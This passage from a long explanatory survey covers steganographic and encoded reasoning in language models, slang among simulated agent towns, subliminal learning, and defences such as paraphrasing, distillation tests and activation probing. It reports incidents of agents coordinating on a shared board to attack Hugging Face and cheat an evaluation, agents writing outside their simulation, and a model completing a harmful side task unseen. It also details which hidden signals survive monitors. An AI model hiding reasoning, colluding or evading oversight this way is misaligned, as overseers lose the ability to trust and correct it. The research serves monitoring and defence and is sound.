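| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not after 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not after 21,000 | 1,900 | Not after 19,000 |
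| Inkling | 1,000 | Not after 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The models learned steganographic reasoning in six of the eleven combinations, taking between 2.4 and 20 times as many training steps as they had for messaging. In the other five, they had not learned it when training stopped. Two of those failures are weaker evidence than the others, because Inkling, and Qwen in the shell game, trained for only twice as many steps as messaging had taken.

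Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. So the difficulty lies in reasoning in a strange form and hiding a message at the same time, rather than in either task alone. Schulz and colleagues suggest that too much has to happen in one pass through the network, because the model must read its last hidden value, work out the next, hide it, and continue a sensible answer about something else. They did not test this explanation, but it fits Karpov's results.

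### A task that makes hiding easy

The models did much better when the cover text was an attempt at a packing puzzle, in which a model tries several ways of filling a container with weighted items and keeps the best one. The hidden task was to track something with two possible states through 24 changes. GPT-5.5 recorded every state correctly and gave the right final answer 92 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when it answered without written reasoning. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so its success depended almost entirely on the hidden text. The other eight models lost track before the end.

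On this puzzle, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to track nine hidden changes perfectly in only about 20 steps of reinforcement learning when the researchers rewarded each correct value. When they rewarded only the final answer, it learned nothing in that time. With the same final-answer reward, a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, was always right by step 30. The prompt had described a method for hiding the values. Nothing in the reward encouraged the larger model to use this method, but it began to do so because the method helped it get the answer right.

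The researchers then changed one hidden value and let the models continue. The two models they had trained on the puzzle by reinforcement learning carried the mistake into 84 and 71 per cent of the later values, so they were mostly reading their own hidden text instead of recalculating.

Schulz and colleagues think the packing puzzle was easy to exploit because it hardly matters which combinations a model tries first. The model can use those choices for the hidden task without making the visible answer worse, so it has less to do at once. Software agents also make many choices that don't affect whether their work succeeds, such as what to name variables, and the researchers recommend that monitors pay special attention to such choices. Still, following two states through 24 changes is far simpler than planning an escape from a company's servers.

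### What the absence of real cases shows

According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model (one that a company has released for use). However, *NEST* cites a 2025 report of AI systems attempting to send hidden messages in the real world, and researchers have seen hidden signals develop between agents in experiments.

Monitors might have missed some cases of hidden reasoning. Karpov's monitor missed about 99 per cent of the best model's single-digit messages. If it had an independent 1 per cent chance of catching each message, it would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 100 messages. A model that regularly hid information would therefore probably set off a few alarms, but investigators would have to distinguish them from false alarms. A model that hid information only on rare, important occasions might set off none.

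The failed attempts to produce steganographic reasoning are stronger evidence against its secret use than the lack of sightings. A model that can't do it when given a method, worked examples and a reward for success is unlikely to be doing it secretly on harder problems. This argument is strongest for the models that researchers trained, most of which were small or medium-sized. Researchers tested the most advanced models only with prompts. On the packing puzzle, the more capable models were the ones that succeeded, both with prompts alone and when only the final answer earned a reward. A model might also find a method that suits it better than any the researchers tried.

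Models may lack the ability to hide their reasoning, but Schulz and colleagues also suggest that they have had little incentive to, because developers put little direct pressure on that reasoning. Models may also be unable to control their chains of thought well enough. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, presents this weakness as a safeguard, though later OpenAI findings suggest that training can reduce the weakness.

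How long the absence is likely to last depends on which explanation is right. If models already have the ability and only lack a reason to use it, a change in training could bring it out quickly. If they lack the ability, capability tests may give developers some warning before it appears. In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, Shiromani describes an attempt with Schulz and others to detect the ability through transfer learning, which is the effect of training on one task on performance in another. Schulz and colleagues could not afford to apply long reinforcement learning to the most advanced models, and they have encouraged safety teams at the leading companies to try it.

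## Slang and shared signals among groups of AI agents

Karpov, like Schulz and colleagues, tested whether models could hide information when someone gave them a method. Groups of AI agents can also develop shared expressions that nobody gave them. The best-known case is Emergence World, a set of simulated towns run by Emergence, an AI company in New York. On 15 September 2026, Robert Booth reported in the Guardian that agents in these towns began using their own phrases and meanings within days. The agents became harder for people to follow as they talked more.

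According to *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company built the towns because most tests of agents consist of a single task scored within minutes or hours. Real agents may run for weeks or months, which is long enough for their behaviour to drift.

### The towns and their phrases

The slang comes from the second run of the experiment, which Emergence described in its report *Emergence World 2*. According to Fernández de Lis's *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (2026), the run lasted 16 days and had eight towns of ten agents each. In seven towns all the agents used the same model, and the eighth had a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools and could read real news. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) adds that they could earn money, vote, and gain or lose reputation, which gave them plenty of reason to talk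 about trust.

| Model | Messages researchers could not understand | Phrase | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Nearly 55% | kintsugi | Resilience of a system | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | About 50% | clean null | A confirmed absence that counts as evidence | 863 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 40% | name-first | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it | 1,065 |
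| DeepSeek v4 Pro | About 20% | forge-smith | An agent that makes tools for others | Not reported |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Under 5% | the ledger remembers | Your past actions will count against you | About 5,000 |
| Mixed models | Not reported | cold read | A check by someone with no stake in the result | 1,472 |

Qwen 3.7 Max also stayed below 5 per cent for almost the whole run, and the town that used Grok 4.3 collapsed on the fourth day. The Guardian reports more than 5,000 uses of "the ledger remembers", and Fernández de Lis reports nearly 5,000 of "ledger remembers who".

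Five thousand uses in 16 days is about 31 a day for each of ten agents. Yet the researchers understood almost everything the Mistral agents wrote, so a phrase can spread through a whole town without obscuring what the agents mean. The difficult messages combined local terms with metaphors. One Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the document had apparently become more accurate after three reviews. A DeepSeek agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage here is a tax on idle wealth, but the rest of the sentence is unclear.

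Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, told the Guardian that the phrases reminded him of James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* and the Irish novelist Flann O'Brien. He compared their effect to that of business jargon, which strengthens solidarity among its users and excludes everyone else. Halliday said much the same about the slang of prisoners and thieves.

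In a follow-up post in *LANGUAGE AND INNOVATION*, Thorne (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate some of the sentences. Its translation conveyed that the paper had improved over three reviews but missed that the reviewers were independent. It interpreted "demurrage" as a charge for delay, the usual meaning in shipping. ChatGPT had only isolated sentences to work from. A monitor that had followed a town from the first day would probably have done better, since De Kock and colleagues found that ten examples were usually enough for a model to explain an Incel term.

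### Jargon or a secret language

Many headlines suggested that the agents were hiding something. They included Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) and Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026).

Andrea Baronchelli, who has studied for twenty years how groups settle on shared words, disagrees, pointing out in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) that Emergence has not shown that the agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations. Some messages were compressed, others relied on shared metaphors, and others used technical terms that had no clear meaning. Emergence also ran each town only once, so nobody knows how reliably such slang would reappear.

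SmarterArticles describes the slang as compression and says that a reader who learns the parts can work out the whole. That description fits "clean null" well, since the phrase replaces a long explanation with two words, but it fits "the ledger remembers" poorly, because repeating a warning 31 times a day saves no words. "The ledger remembers" seems to have worked more like a proverb or a slogan.

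The percentages are also hard to interpret without a comparison. An outsider reading the internal messages of a hospital or a software company might not understand many of them either. A better test would use the episodes of deliberate deception that Fernández de Lis reports in the towns. If the agents used slang to conceal things, it should have been more common when they were deceiving someone. According to SmarterArticles, as of late September Emergence had not released the full records outsiders would need to check this.

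Innocent jargon can still make monitoring harder. Niall Curry, a linguist at the University of Birmingham, told the Guardian that if people can't understand an exchange between agents, they may not be sure what the agents did. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology told CNN that following many agents is like monitoring a thousand people all talking out loud (Eadicicco, 2026, *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?*).

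### A message board with its own rules

In a more serious case in 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluations found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared board. Some used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the hope of cheating on an evaluation. METR and Redwood Research investigated. According to Baronchelli's account of their findings, the agents had developed conventions for identifying themselves, sharing files and managing resources, and they treated words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" as authoritative. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task but joined because it seemed useful to the group.

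The Guardian quotes messages from the board that range from plain English to long strings of capitals and abbreviations. METR could still use the agents' reasoning and examined about 1,300 raw chains of thought. Chris Painter of METR told Eadicicco that he worries future investigators will find only numbers.

Baronchelli argues that the conventions helped the agents organise the attack once it was under way, but did not cause it. The words with the most authority were ordinary English ones, which suggests that a group can coordinate something harmful without disguising its vocabulary. A monitor that looked only for strange language could miss such coordination.

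### The negotiation bots of 2017

The idea that AI systems had invented a secret language was already familiar from a 2017 experiment in which Facebook researchers trained two programs to bargain over a set of objects. The reward depended on the deal and did not encourage grammatical English. As the programs trained against each other, their messages turned into repetitive strings such as "balls have zero to me to me". The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to keep the language closer to English.

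News reports claimed that Facebook had shut down an AI in a panic because it had invented its own language. SmarterArticles recounts how Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, tried to correct the story. The language did drift, much as o3's vocabulary did later, but in this case two programs were adapting to each other, and nobody had given them a reason to hide their meaning.

### How a group settles on a word

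Baronchelli took the title of his post from a 2006 paper he co-wrote, *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. The paper studies the Naming Game, a simple model of how a population comes to use the same word without anyone choosing it. Two agents meet, and one of them uses a word it knows for some object. If the other agent doesn't know the word, it learns it. If it does, both agents forget every other word they had for that object. A word that is slightly more common succeeds more often, which makes it more common still. The agents use many different words at first, then nearly all of them switch to the same one, and the switch is sharper in larger populations.

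In 2015, Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli paired volunteers, asked both to name the same face, and paid them when their names matched. Each person saw only their partner's choice. When anyone could be paired with anyone else, one name spread until everybody used it, but when people met only certain others, local names could survive. Baronchelli and others later found that language models also reached shared conventions in a similar game. The groups could develop a bias that none of their members had individually, so testing a single model may not show how a group of them will behave.

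Shared words are rarer in less controlled settings. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), co-authored by Baronchelli, tracked the names that agents coined in more than 2.5 million messages from eight simulated towns, 40 simpler grid worlds and a public social network. The agents coined many names, but few spread. Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had encountered often, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined it. Shorter names did better in the towns and on the social network. The names that spread through a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, which a group needs to discuss.

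The agents in one simulated town tried to write outside their simulation, then coined a burst of new names. They may have needed words for unfamiliar things, or they may have been more excited or more cautious. A monitor could treat such a burst as a reason to look more closely, even before anyone knew what the names meant.

Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes GlossoGen, a platform for studying how agents' language changes in controlled experiments. In one scenario, an agent has to describe a sick alien's symptoms to a doctor, and the alien gets worse if they take too long. Repeating the task gives both agents a reason to develop shorthand. The researchers also note that this shorthand makes it harder for a person to take over from one of the agents.

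### What models share before they meet

People who invent a code usually have to explain it to each other, but two copies of one model may not need to, because they have the same network and will often interpret an odd phrase the same way. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, reports that slang was weaker in Emergence World when agents used different models, although "cold read" still spread in the mixed town. Identical models don't always converge on the same words either. In follow-up experiments by Baronchelli's team, separate populations settled on different labels for objects with no distinguishing features.

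Different companies' models also have a lot in common because they learned from much of the same text. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this helps them understand each other. Models compressed documents without keeping them readable for people, producing a mix of abbreviations, symbols and fragments of several languages. In the best case, the compressed text used 27.9 per cent as many tokens as the original, and a model that read it kept 99.5 per cent of its accuracy on questions about the document.

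University students answered questions about ten such texts much less accurately than questions about the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate. When two agents exchanged compressed messages, they used 39 to 44 per cent fewer tokens and kept at least 96.6 per cent of their usual score. Companies pay for every token, so they could have a commercial reason to let agents write this way.

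Other models could read the compressed text. Claude answered 94.4 per cent of questions correctly from GPT-5.4's compressed text, against 94.9 per cent from the originals. It scored 76.6 per cent on Kimi's compressed text, higher than Kimi's own score of 68.7 per cent. A developer could therefore often use another company's model as a monitor. A simple program could also flag such text by its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity rose from about 8 to 109 for one DeepSeek model.

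### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found a signal that neither people nor models could read. They called the effect subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers in the required format, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

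Harmful traits could pass to a student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. But the effect did not appear when the teacher and the student came from different base models.

A much simplified network shows why the starting point matters. Suppose it has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its preference for owls depends on *b*, and the numbers it writes depend on *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its *a* by 1 and its *b* by 2, so *a* + *b* rises by 3. A student that starts with the same network is trained only to copy the teacher's numbers. This training raises *a* and *b* equally, by 1.5 each, until the sum matches. Because *b* has risen, so has the student's preference for owls, although there were no references to owls in its training data. In a different network, the numbers written might depend on parameters that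 have nothing to do with owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this for a small step of training. They also found that models did not pick up the trait just from reading the lists, so two agents could not use this effect to pass each other plans in conversation. The effect matters more when a developer trains a new model on text from an older one of the same family. A monitor could inspect every line and find nothing wrong, because the lists contain no message to decode. The developer would need to know which model wrote the text and whether that model had harmful traits.

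### When two agents share a reward

Joint training can also produce a signal that carries a message. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024), Yohan Mathew and colleagues studied language models whose reward encouraged them to pass on information that an overseer did not want them to state. The models could learn steganography, which means hiding the information in ordinary-looking text, even when the researchers had only set a badly designed reward and had not asked for concealment.

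Suppose one agent writes descriptions of people from two groups, another reads them and guesses each person's group, and both are rewarded when the guess is right. By chance, the writer uses "diligent" for 55 per cent of the people in one group and 45 per cent in the other. If the groups are the same size, a reader that guesses from this word alone will be right 55 per cent of the time. That is slightly better than random guessing, so training can strengthen both the writer's habit and the reader's reliance on it. This can happen without the agents discussing the signal or planning to deceive anyone.

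This is the clearest route to a private code between agents, because it rewards them for being understood and penalizes them for speaking plainly. The agents in Emergence World had no such reward. But passing on one fact about a person is a form of messaging, which Schulz and colleagues found much easier than steganographic reasoning. An outsider may also be able to read the signal, as an ordinary model could in Anwar and colleagues' loan experiment.

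### Teaching and guarding a code

Older gay men decided whom to teach Polari, and some Angloromani speakers refused to explain their words to researchers. The agents in the simulated towns instead picked up phrases from the messages around them. A monitor that reads those messages has the same examples to learn from, so slang that spreads this way is hard to keep secret.

Human groups also punish people who give a code away. In the Polish prisons that Halliday described, a man who sold the secret language to the police could lose his standing among the inmates. Thorne asked ChatGPT whether agents might be forming communities of this kind, with their own loyalties and outsiders. It suggested looking for agents that correct or exclude others for using the wrong words, or that speak differently to different audiences. These are sensible tests, and an agent that only adopts a colleague's phrase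 does not meet any of them. A researcher could also add a new agent to a town and see whether the others explain "cold read" when it asks.

When the agents on the message board encountered impostors, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, which lets readers check who wrote them. Signing does not encrypt a message, so an investigator can still read it.

If a slang exists only in the agents' messages and stored memories, developers can remove it by starting new copies without those messages and memories. The new copies might develop slang again, though probably with different words. Restarting would not remove a signal that the agents had learned through training, because every new copy would already have it.

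## Paraphrasing as a test and a defence

A developer can destroy a hidden signal without finding it. The paraphrasing defence does this by rewriting a text in different words that keep its plain meaning. In the sorting-office example, the first letters of "Lovely afternoon, tea excellent" spelled "late". If a supervisor who knows nothing about the scheme rewrites the note as "It's a fine day and the tea is very good", the friend still learns about the weather and the tea, but the initials no longer spell anything.

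While a system is running, developers can interrupt a model as it reasons, replace each passage with a paraphrase, and make the model continue from the new text. They can also put a paraphraser between two agents, so that each reads only a reworded version of the other's messages. To test whether a model's wording carries hidden content, researchers paraphrase reasoning the model has already written, train a copy of the model on the paraphrased text, and check whether this copy does worse than one trained on the original.

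### How many hidden bits survive

Roger and Greenblatt proposed the defence in their 2023 paper *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They first showed that a model could benefit from hidden reasoning. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give answers that matched a user's politics, which it could infer only by calculating which presidential election the user was referring to. When it answered immediately, it matched the user's views 54 per cent of the time. When it learned to record the result in its choice of a bland opening sentence, it matched them 80 per cent of the time. Random opening sentences did not help, so the gain came from the information in the choice.

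They then measured how much hidden information survives a paraphrase. Models were poor at hiding information, so the researchers wrote programs to do it, some of them adapted from watermarking, which marks AI-written text so that software can identify it later. Each program hid a random string of bits in a model's answer to an everyday request or a mathematics question. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the answer, and another program tried to recover the bits. If a message has n bits and a fraction f of messages arrive intact, the average amount of information per answer is

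C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

The formula treats any message that doesn't arrive intact as completely scrambled, so it slightly underestimates how much information gets through. If messages are 30 bits long and 5 per cent arrive intact, C is about 1.2 bits.

Some of the programs could hide several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the programs that damaged the answers most got more than 1 bit through the paraphrasing.

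A kilobyte is roughly 170 words of English. To multiply 47 by 36, a model might first work out that 47 times 30 is 1,410, which takes 11 bits to record. At 3 bits per kilobyte, the model would need more than 600 words to pass that number to itself in secret. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that this limit makes encoded reasoning mostly useless. The limit gives less protection against hidden messages, because one agent needs only a single bit to tell another whether to go ahead with a plan.

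The limit applies to the programs they tried, and a better method might exceed it. They also left out methods designed to exploit the paraphraser's weaknesses, because they reasoned that a developer would train the paraphraser after finishing the main model and so could correct those weaknesses.

### What a paraphraser can't safely change

The developer has to trust the paraphraser, which usually means using a weaker model, because a more capable one might recognise the code and preserve it. Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase GPT-4's mathematical reasoning, and the paraphrased reasoning kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage in quality. A weaker model can therefore reword reasoning it couldn't have produced itself.

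But the paraphraser can't reword everything. If an agent chooses a large prime number for an encryption program, the paraphraser may be unable to find another suitable prime, even if it flags the choice as a possible message. If the agent writes two instructions in a certain order, the paraphraser may be unable to determine whether swapping them would break the program. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising the agent for making such choices unnecessarily. For example, a developer could require it to take its primes from a standard library.

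This is a serious limitation for messages between agents, which often contain code, file names and figures that must arrive unchanged. Some learned signals may survive paraphrasing even in ordinary prose. Anwar and colleagues cite *Hidden in Plain Text*, the study of agents trained with a shared reward, as evidence that some codes can withstand it.

Paraphrasing also doesn't stop harmful messages in plain language, like some of those on the board where agents organised the attack on Hugging Face, so a monitor still has to read the messages. It should read the originals as well as the paraphrases, because strange wording may be the first sign that something is wrong.

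### Testing whether the wording mattered

Researchers call it distillation when they train one model to imitate another's text. The distillation test for hidden content has four steps:

1. Collect reasoning that led to correct answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning.
2. Have another model paraphrase it.
3. Take two copies of the base model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Train one copy on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases.
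4. Give both copies new problems, let them reason in the way they have learned, and compare their accuracy.

If the original wording held useful hidden information, only the first copy could learn to use it, so the second should do worse.

Suppose the base model solves 30 per cent of the problems when it answers immediately, and the copy trained on original reasoning solves 80 per cent. If the copy trained on paraphrases solves 79 per cent, the original wording seems to have contributed almost nothing. If it solves only 60 per cent, it has lost 20 of the 50 percentage points that the original reasoning added. Hidden content could explain that loss, but the paraphraser might also have dropped a necessary step or written in a style that is harder for the base model to learn.

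A small gap is reassuring only if the paraphraser removed a good part of any code. As a rough estimate,

contribution of hidden content = gap in accuracy / share of the code removed

If paraphrasing removed half of the code, the invented one-point gap would mean that hidden content accounted for two points. If it removed only a twentieth, the same gap would mean that hidden content accounted for 20 points. If it removed none, the gap would be zero however much the model relied on the code.

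### Results for Claude models

Fabien Roger ran this test at Anthropic for *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025). He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies were nearly equally accurate on 1,500 competition problems sampled from the MATH dataset.

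The gap was about 1.4 percentage points, judging by a calculation in Roger's reply to a reader, and could be due to chance in a sample of 1,500. He would have been very surprised if paraphrasing had removed less than a fifth of any code, so he multiplied the gap by five and estimated that hidden reasoning contributed at most about 7 points. Written reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. He said that a gap of 5 points in a later model would worry him much more. By the same calculation, hidden content could then account for 25 points.

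Roger also tested whether the text helped only by giving the model more time to compute. He trained a smaller model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, and it did badly, as did one trained to leave its reasoning blank. In another experiment, he deleted words from the reasoning at random. Deleting 5 per cent lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20 per cent lowered it a lot, but the drop was about the same for original and paraphrased reasoning. He considers this result ambiguous, because badly damaged text may simply be hard to learn from.

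Roger's readers also pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closely related to the model it was paraphrasing, so it might have recognised and preserved a code. Roger thought this very unlikely but wanted to see other paraphrasers tried. Readers added that the model had plenty of room to write, so it had little reason to compress its reasoning into a code. Roger agreed that the test would be worth repeating on reasoning written under a tighter length limit.

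Anthropic has since used the test on newer models before releasing them. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports it under the heading "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking". Claude Sonnet 4 did the paraphrasing. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Claude Opus 4.6*, training on the paraphrases did not harm performance.

For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic used 9,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning and again had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase them. It tested the two trained copies on an internal mathematics benchmark, with 16 attempts at each question, and found their performance "very similar". The company concludes that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its mathematical reasoning.

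The reasoning came from an earlier version of the model because the test is expensive. Anthropic argues that this makes little difference, since most of the reinforcement learning was already complete and a code would probably develop gradually. That argument is reasonable for a code that slowly becomes more useful, but less convincing for an abrupt change late in training, like the one Schulz and colleagues produced on their packing puzzle in about 20 steps.

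Anthropic also warns that a model using no private code can still leave important things out of its reasoning. In a separate test, Mythos Preview sometimes completed a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, even while reasoning at length. Its success rate was low, but no earlier Claude model had managed this. Paraphrasing would not help in such cases.

### A paraphraser that leaves the code in place

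In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues knew of no leading developer except Anthropic that had published tests for encoded reasoning. They object that equal scores from a model trained on the original reasoning and one trained on the paraphrased version could have two opposite explanations. The original may have contained no code, or it may have contained one that the paraphraser failed to remove, so both models learned from text containing it.

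To see how likely such a failure is, the researchers returned to the loan applications they had used in other experiments. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to secretly signal each applicant's nationality in its summaries. As before, nationality determined the correct decision, and the model had to decide from the summary alone. The researchers planted six signals, one at a time: two in the formatting, two in the word choice or grammar, and two in the meaning, such as how favourably the summary interpreted the facts. Before paraphrasing, the model made the correct decision every time.

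They then made a mild and a strong paraphrase of the summaries. The mild version used instructions adapted from Roger's, and the strong version told the paraphraser to disrupt every possible hidden signal. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Where the signals were | Correct decisions after mild paraphrasing | Correct decisions after strong paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
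| Words or grammar | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

The mild paraphraser eliminated only one of the six signals. The strong one weakened all four signals in formatting and wording but had almost no effect on those in the meaning. This is expected, since a paraphraser is supposed to preserve meaning.

The score of 38 per cent, apparently the strong paraphraser's best result, is well below what guessing would achieve. The paraphraser probably tended to replace one of the two signal words with the other, so a reader who realised this could reverse every decision and be right 62 per cent of the time. One of Roger's readers had raised the same problem. If a paraphraser turns every numbered list into a bulleted one, a model can learn that bullets now mean what numbers used to. To break the link, the paraphraser has to use one format throughout or choose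 between them at random. Roger tried both, with rules for a standard style and some randomness in the wording.

The strong paraphraser also damaged the contents of 12 to 24 per cent of the summaries, depending on the signal. It turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones in one case, and 12 years into "a decade and a half" in another. When the researchers applied it to summaries with no hidden signal, correct rejections fell from 67 to 59 per cent, apparently because the vaguer wording hid applicants' financial problems. A developer who used this paraphraser in the distillation test might find a gap and wrongly conclude that the model had a code.

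Zhou and May reach a similar conclusion about reasoning in *Conceptual Steganography* (2026). Signals carried by the structure of an argument survived ordinary paraphrasing better than signals carried by particular words, but a paraphraser targeting that kind of structure removed much of the signal.

The training step can also fail. Anwar and colleagues note that the base model may not learn a code from the limited number of examples it sees. This is plausible, because some of the models Schulz and colleagues trained needed thousands of steps to learn steganographic reasoning, even from worked examples. If the base model doesn't learn the code, neither copy benefits from it, and their scores are again equal. A developer could look for this by comparing both copies with the model that wrote the reasoning. If both did much worse, they might not have learned something that the original model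 used, though models trained by imitation often do worse for other reasons.

These experiments show that the test can miss a code, but they don't show that any Claude model had one. The researchers planted the signals themselves, and their paraphraser was a much smaller model than Claude Sonnet 4 is likely to be. A loan summary also leaves more room for tone than the solution to a mathematics problem. The test still gives good evidence against a code that depends on particular words or formatting, provided the paraphraser changes them thoroughly. It gives weak evidence against a code that depends on the choice of examples or the order in which a model tries approaches.

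The most useful improvement would be to plant known signals in some of the reasoning before paraphrasing it, as Anwar and colleagues did, and measure how many survive. The developer could then estimate the share of a code that the paraphraser removes, which Roger had to guess. Anwar and colleagues themselves recommend measuring the steganographic gap, and report that it detected all six planted signals. But the developer has to choose the right task for it, whereas the distillation test needs only the problems the model was already solving.

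### The cost of paraphrasing everything

A developer runs the distillation test once or twice per model, but paraphrasing as a defence has to run every time the model does. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, paraphrasing barely affected the quality of mathematical reasoning but lowered scores on everyday requests by 8 per cent. Some of those requests depend on exact wording, as a poem does.

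In October 2023, paraphrasing GPT-4's answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo added only 5 per cent to the price but 50 per cent to the waiting time. The smaller model was only twice as fast, so an answer that took GPT-4 ten seconds to write took another five to paraphrase. The prices are out of date, but the same calculation applies to current models. A developer who wants a more capable paraphraser, to avoid errors like the ones in the loan summaries, will usually have to pay more and wait longer.

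Interrupting a model's reasoning can also lower its accuracy. In an exploratory experiment, Roger asked Claude to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, and its accuracy on MATH fell by 7 per cent before he had paraphrased anything. If a model does worse when a paraphraser repeatedly interrupts it, the interruptions may be the cause, so the drop is not evidence of a code. This is one reason Roger trained new copies on paraphrased text instead of paraphrasing the model's reasoning as it worked.

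One of Roger's readers suggested training the model with a paraphraser constantly intervening, so that it gets used to having its words changed. This might also make the model less likely to drift into a vocabulary like o3's, because it gains nothing from eccentric words if it never sees its exact wording again. But Roger saw a risk that the model would learn a version of the code that survives paraphrasing. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever still works, including signals in the meaning if only those get through. Skaf and colleagues saw a simpler form of this when their model switched to a new notation each time they penalised the old one.

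A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the paraphraser out of training and using it only on the finished model. The paraphrased text will then be less like the text the model was trained on, so the model may perform worse. The developer also has to keep the paraphraser's output out of the training data for later models, or those models could adapt to it too.

### Translating the reasoning instead

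Instead of paraphrasing a model's reasoning to remove hidden meaning, developers could try to recover that meaning by translation. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, suggests that if a model's reasoning becomes unreadable, developers might still use another system to extract a version that a monitor can follow. For a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, Schulz argues that the extracted text need not reproduce all of the model's reasoning, as long as the model can't reason its way to a catastrophe without the monitor detecting it.

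Reasoning that mixes English and Chinese is easy to translate, but text like the illegible passages from Claude Mythos 5 is much harder, because a translator that doesn't understand a passage may produce a fluent guess. The distillation test would have similar trouble with such text, because a paraphraser can't preserve a meaning it doesn't understand. The copy trained on its paraphrases would probably do worse whether or not the passages hid anything.

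Developers can check a translation by giving it back to the model. If the model reaches the same answer from the translated text, the translation has probably kept what the model needed. Anwar and colleagues used this principle to train a small paraphraser on reasoning from their coin-tracking experiment. They rewarded it when an outside model could use the rewritten text as well as the original model, and penalised it when the original model's answer changed. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the steganographic gap by making the reasoning clearer to the outside model. A paraphraser trained without the reward for closing the gap did not have this effect.

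They also found that the outside model worked out the code words more often when they made it reason for longer. A developer could therefore use more computing power to decode only the suspicious passages. However, the coin has only two states, and a code for a complicated plan would give the outside model far more to work out.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works. Fang and Marks did this to reconstruct English reasoning from a model writing in rot13. Unlike a paraphraser, this method can sometimes detect a thought the model never writes down.

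Anthropic studied whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. Researchers recorded the model's activations for pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not, and subtracted one set from the other to find directions associated with being tested. They then weakened activity along such directions while the model worked. With one of them weakened, the model less often mentioned that it was being tested and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with harmful requests. Weakening random directions had much less effect.

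Researchers looked for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested but did not say so. They used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, on 50 randomly chosen tokens in each transcript of a contrived blackmail scenario. A Claude model then checked whether any of the descriptions mentioned being tested. A very high share of transcripts had at least one such description, including many in which Opus 4.6 had written nothing about a test. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these cases, and so would any comparison of original and paraphrased text.

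The method can easily raise false alarms, because one suspicious description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2 per cent of tokens, independently, it would flag 64 per cent of innocent transcripts. Researchers therefore need to know how often it flags transcripts in which the model has no reason to suspect a test.

They also have to decide what to look for. Anthropic tried to reduce this problem with Claude Opus 4.5 by listing the internal features whose activity had changed most during training, without choosing a topic in advance, but people then had to interpret the list. Features for fictional storytelling had become more active in several tests of misconduct, and Anthropic could only suggest that the model might be treating those scenarios as stories.

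## How much reasoning still has to be written down

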